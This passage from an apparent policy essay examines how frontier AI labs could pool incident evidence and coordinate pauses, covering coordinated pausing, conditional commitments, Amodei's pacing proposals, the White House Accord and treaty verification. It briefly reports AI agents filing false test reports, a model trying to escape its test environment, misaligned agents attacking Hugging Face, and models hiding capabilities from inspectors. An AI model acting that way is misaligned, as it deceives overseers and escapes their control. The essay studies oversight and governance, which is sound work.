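Suppose each of the five laboratories checks 10,000 agent runs a month. At each laboratory, logging errors make five runs a month look like false test reports, and the common fault adds one more. Over a year, one laboratory would expect 60 suspicious runs without the fault and 72 with it. Chance typically moves such a count by about 8 in either direction, so the laboratory could not be confident that anything was wrong. All five together would expect 300 without the fault and 360 with it, and chance would typically move that total by only about 17. The increase would be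 hard to attribute to chance, although none of the runs would trigger a report under any of the laws.

This works only if the laboratories count the same thing in the same way and report how many runs they checked. They would also have to know the normal rate of logging errors, since a change in software could also raise the count. An AI scheme could produce these figures because laboratories keep records of what their agents do, whereas ASRS can't because nobody knows how many flights went wrong without a report.

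Companies might still prefer not to count. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal protection for what developers report in good faith, or a deposit that they pay on joining and get back gradually as they take part. The protection should probably cover the act of reporting, not the harm itself. If reporting erased a company's liability for customers' injuries, the company would have less reason to fix the fault.

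Critics can fairly object that trivial reports would overwhelm such a scheme. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial test, in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Analysts would need only monthly counts of common behaviour and full accounts of new or unusual cases. But the collision in Washington shows that even a well-organised count is useless unless somebody is responsible for acting when it gets too high.

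Sharing counts puts fewer trade secrets at risk than sharing detailed accounts, because a rate of false test reports reveals little about how a laboratory trained its agents. Publishing each laboratory's rate could still embarrass the one with the worst figure. A neutral body could instead publish the combined total and tell each laboratory privately where it stands, as INPO does with its grades. The body would also have to examine each laboratory's figures separately, since a total can hide a fault that only one laboratory has.

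Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, because companies can use shared information to fix prices or hold back products. In 2014, American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. Sharing fault rates through an independent body seems similar to those exchanges. Sharing release dates and development speeds would be much riskier, but that matters more for agreements to pause than for pooling evidence.

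A central body could also become a single point of failure. Hackers would want its descriptions of how agents escape, and the industry could come to control it. Its errors would spread widely because laboratories that trusted its judgement might stop checking for themselves, as Davis-Besse's neighbours might have done if they had relied on its inspectors. In the network model of Fernández Domingos and colleagues, false reassurance did the most damage when it came from the best-connected members. To help catch errors, two bodies could analyse the same figures separately, or the central body could let outside researchers check its work.

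Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks the recipients also need to prepare. He proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record what they would do in given scenarios, what evidence would lead them to do it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. They might find, for example, that each of the five laboratories planned to wait for another to confirm the fault.

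Mengesha recognises that companies like to keep their plans vague, and that a trigger set too low would produce so many false alarms that people would start to ignore it. He also observes that nuclear safety and public health built trust over decades of practice, often after disasters. AI developers would have to build that trust before knowing which dangers they would face.

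## Ways to act on the evidence together

Suppose a neutral body has combined the five laboratories' fault rates, and everyone accepts that the agents share a fault. The laboratories still have to stop running them, and a laboratory that stops alone loses more than one that stops with its rivals. Several proposals try to get developers to stop or slow down together. They differ mostly in whom they bind and in what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

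### When one failed test stops everyone

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a safety test, its rivals should pause too. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back related research so that others can't quickly copy the capability.
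3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme affects only models that resemble the one that failed, and developers might use it many times. Companies could prepare by planning other work for their computers and by not promising release dates.

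A developer has less to fear from a failed test if the failure also stops its competitors. It still has some reason to avoid strict tests, because even a shared pause delays its income.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What developers do | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | They agree in advance on the conditions for pausing | The agreement, which could be a binding contract |
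| Shared auditor | They let one auditor test their models, and all pause if any model fails | Their agreements with the auditor |
| Law | They must run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities | Penalties such as fines |

All four lack two important definitions. Alaga and Schuett do not say what counts as failing. They want the bar for failure to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They also do not say how closely a rival's model must resemble the failed one, though they suggest comparing design, size, training data and computing power. A developer that wanted to keep working could dispute either point.

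Compliance is also hard to check, though staff could report a company that skipped its tests, or an outside body could have the right to read documents and attend meetings. A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing it for anyone to download, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models that way.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for a developer pausing over its own model, but it does not show that the experts would want a developer to pause over another developer's model.

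The scheme works best for a capability that one test can reveal. It would not catch the fault in the five laboratories' agents if each laboratory judged only its own evidence, because none has enough evidence to show its agents failing a test. A shared auditor could apply the test to the combined figures. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme for dangerous capabilities, but say it could also use tests of alignment.

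### Why competition law gets in the way

Alaga and Schuett single out competition law as an obstacle. Rivals who agree to delay their products may be acting as a cartel, even if they call the delay a safety measure. It is reasonable to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

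A shared auditor might avoid some of the problem, because each developer would hear about a failed test from the auditor instead of a competitor. A law requiring the pause would do more, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal among themselves, but it would have to exist before the danger arose.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Laboratories could also protect themselves by making conditional commitments. Suppose each of the three laboratories in the earlier example promises to hold back only if the other two make the same promise. If anyone refuses, nobody has to hold back and all three speed up. The table shows what one laboratory can expect, in billions of dollars.

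| Other laboratories that promise | Result if it promises | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −2 |
| One | −2 | −2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

A conditional promise never makes the laboratory worse off, and it saves the laboratory $2 billion if the other two promise too. An unconditional promise would be much riskier, because the other two could speed up anyway and leave the laboratory with an expected loss of $8 billion.

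The laboratories have to decide how many of them must promise to hold back before the promises take effect. If two were enough, those two would hold back while the third sped up, and each of the two would expect to lose $4 billion. In a three-way race each would lose only $2 billion, so in this example all three have to join.

With five laboratories and the same stakes for each, an agreement among three would be enough to benefit its members. Each member would expect to lose $8 billion, compared with $10 billion if all five raced. But the two laboratories that stayed out would each expect to gain $2 billion, so every laboratory would prefer to be one of those two. Requiring all five to join would remove that temptation and bring everyone's expected loss to zero, but a single refusal would block the agreement.

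A promise also has to be credible. A laboratory that secretly sped up while the other two kept their word would gain $6 billion. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. Suppose the laboratories face the same choice every year, and the other two respond to cheating by racing from then on. The cheat would lose $2 billion in each later year, which would wipe out its gain after three years. A company that needed quick growth might accept those later losses.

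Mengesha suggests bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. In this example, the bond would have to exceed $6 billion if inspectors caught every cheat, or $12 billion if they caught half.

An ambiguous trigger weakens even a well-backed promise to pause. Suppose a test gives a borderline result, and each of three laboratories independently has an 80% chance of reading it as a reason to pause. All three would pause only 51% of the time. In 48% of cases, one or two would pause but not all, and those that had paused could not tell honest disagreement from cheating. Punishing every refusal could restart the race over a mistake, but excusing every refusal would let any laboratory claim that it had read the result differently. If one auditor with the same 80% chance read the result for everyone, all three would pause 80% of the time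 and the group would never split.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing potentially dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

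A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. But in Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory still achieved 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

The new condition also differs from the conditional promises above because it depends on Anthropic's position in the race, not on what its rivals agree to do. A company that is well ahead loses little by slowing down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pause by the leader ends the danger once safety has caught up. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither pauses. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take the most risk when the race is close, so the rule would fail when restraint mattered most. Two level companies could still each offer to stop if the other did.

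Mengesha describes a similar provision, under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha likes the openness of the condition but points out that it relaxes a commitment. If other developers adopted the same provision, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

### What AI company employees asked for

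On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By late September it had more than 1,300.

The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They also wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause, and the letter commits nobody to anything, so there is nothing to verify or enforce.

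The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* describes some signatories' doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

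The companies were not necessarily ready to slow down either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI put the need to pace the frontier at "some point in the future".

Schulman thought the letter's main value was building shared awareness that companies needed to coordinate, and this may be what it did best. Employees who had worried privately could now see that hundreds of colleagues and several of their bosses shared the worry. But 267 people signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of them may still have thought it risky to be seen asking for restraint.

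### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

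He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its models and its training methods.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
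3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step bound anyone immediately, through pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI. Six METR researchers have had this access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Amodei wanted the extra time for alignment research. He believed that another year or two of it before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thought researchers could learn a lot about both from current models.

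A delay would postpone AI's benefits, which Amodei acknowledges more readily than many advocates of restraint. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes people. Suppose AI would bring 50 years of equal benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay would sacrifice about 2% of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. This calculation counts everyone's benefits equally, though, and someone who died during the year of delay would receive none.

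### The proposed law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would make restraint compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* gives the details. It would apply only to frontier companies and have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
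- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he gives no figures for the thresholds.

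The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. The table shows how many model generations a company could build in a year, assuming it needs each model to build the next and makes no progress while it waits.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

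A 60-day wait would slow progress by a third if building a successor took four months, and by two thirds if it took one month. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its previous model. It could also release many small improvements and claim that none was "much more capable", which is another version of the ambiguous trigger.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Amodei describes this wait and the company's six-week training delay as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't rely on them when deciding whether to slow down.

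Amodei thinks voluntary steps spread through a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy the practice to compete. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi likes the idea but replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the AI race to set an example, which pushes others to go faster too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and now says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

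### Making developers prove safety first

A stricter approach would require developers to present a *safety case* before training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit one for each installation.

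Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under a system of warnings, a developer carries on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, so weak and scattered evidence favours carrying on. With a safety-case rule, the developer could not start training until a regulator had checked its safety argument and found it convincing, so the same uncertainty would favour waiting.

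Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the developer would have to predict its behaviour from smaller or earlier models. This works only if faults appear in weaker systems first. Amodei's proposed law comes close to this approach, since it would require a risk assessment when training begins and let regulators block the run.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that pacing would benefit the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms' profits.

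Whether this is right depends on the details. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops, which helps challengers. A law like Amodei's would exempt smaller companies, but it could still stop a challenger that was nearing the frontier, which would preserve the leaders' advantage. A new company might also find it harder than Anthropic to pay for tests and evaluators.

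Others object that the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first.

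The risk of helping foreign rivals limits how long any national slowdown could last. If American laboratories were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend at most nine months on safety before the Chinese laboratories caught up, assuming those laboratories did not slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models.

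This makes it harder to reach an agreement with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. By agreeing, China would accept a slower pace while it was behind and American policy was meant to keep it there. It might still want some limits, since a loss of control over AI in either country could harm both.

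### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto reports, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* *Accord* quotes its terms. Each company agreed to:

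- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack other systems
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an independent outsider assess them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense, though for now the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would help police one another, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The accord adds no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, though the company would risk its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled investors or customers.

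The checks may still reveal faults inside each company. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors would need records of what data went into a model, how the model changed and what it did after deployment. Without those records, they could check only whether a company had controls, not whether the controls worked.

The accord does much less to combine evidence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. Five auditors could each find a few odd log entries in a different laboratory and conclude that they meant little. The companies could combine these findings at their regular meetings, but only if they chose to discuss them.

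The lack of penalties was a political choice, since the US government had already shown that it could restrict models. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. But these restrictions applied to particular models and did not set one limit for every company.

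As of early December, the United States had no law that set a pace for frontier AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027. Punto Informatico suggests a law may have better prospects in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

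The table compares what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | To do what | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own pledges | Give outsiders access like that of employees | The evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies that agree, or that a law covers | Follow common standards and limits on speed | Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement or law |
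| Coordination with China and others | Governments that agree | Follow terms they have yet to negotiate | Inspectors or monitoring that both sides accept | Depends on the agreement |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Maintain controls and audits | Internal teams, outside assessors and board committees | Loss of reputation |
| Safety cases before training | Developers that a law covers | Show in advance that a model will be safe enough | A regulator | No permission to train |
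| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier companies in the country | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, wait before self-improvement and stay within capability thresholds | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block training, use or release |

### What countries would have to verify

A treaty on the pace of AI would need an answer to the suspicion that the other side was cheating. Inspectors would have to establish several things:

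- **Where the computing power is.** A country could keep to the rules in every declared data centre and train a model in a secret one. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, but a company might spread the work over many small ones.
- **What the chips are doing.** The same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run safety experiments. Inspectors would have to tell these apart without copying the model or learning trade secrets.
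- **How capable the newest models are.** Better methods can produce a stronger model with the same computing power, so counting chips would not be enough. Inspectors would also need to test models that companies use internally, and make sure that a model was not hiding what it could do.
- **Whether companies are keeping to the waiting periods.** A finished model could start helping to build its successor without any outward sign.

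Arms control offers only a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country. A missile has to leave the plant to be useful, whereas an AI model can do its most important work inside the data centre, and anyone with access can copy the model.

Inspectors would also have to find a breach soon enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and is secretly training a model in one of them. If inspectors visited five at random every three months, they would have a 25% chance of finding the right one in each round and a 68% chance over a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longest detection delay that still allows pacing to continue depends on how great the danger is, so detection within a year might be soon enough for one hazard and too late for another.

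Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals to keep the United States and China cooperating through the threat of sabotaging or destroying each other's data centres. Such threats would give a treaty a severe penalty for breaches, but countries would still need to verify compliance. A country that misread ordinary work as a breach could start a conflict.

### Which problem each proposal would solve

| Proposal | Lack of shared evidence | Misaligned incentives |
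|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Helps a little, by telling rivals about a clear failure | Does not solve |
| Pausing under a shared auditor | Helps, if the auditor may combine results | Helps, by stopping rivals at the same time |
| Conditional promises | Do not solve, and need a trigger that everyone reads alike | Help, if enough laboratories join and cheating is visible and costly |
| Anthropic's lead-based pause | Does not solve | Does not solve in a close race |
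| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Shows that concern is widespread, but adds no evidence about models | Does not solve |
| Embedded evaluators | Help, if they may compare what they find across companies | Do not solve alone, but make promises easier to check |
| White House Accord | Helps within each company | Does not solve |
| Safety cases before training | Help, by making developers produce evidence | Help, if a regulator can refuse permission |
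| Amodei's proposed law | Helps, through tests and incident reports | Helps among the companies it covers, but not between countries |

A binding rule could still be a bad one. Regulators would have to choose thresholds that scientists can't yet locate, and an agreement among laboratories could ignore harm to everyone else. A legal limit could correct for this only if the officials who set it gave that harm enough weight and resisted pressure from the companies.

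Nearly all of these proposals also rely on somebody finding a dangerous model. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never trigger a pause, because every model involved could pass its tests. Slowing frontier AI development would at least give people more time to notice such a change.
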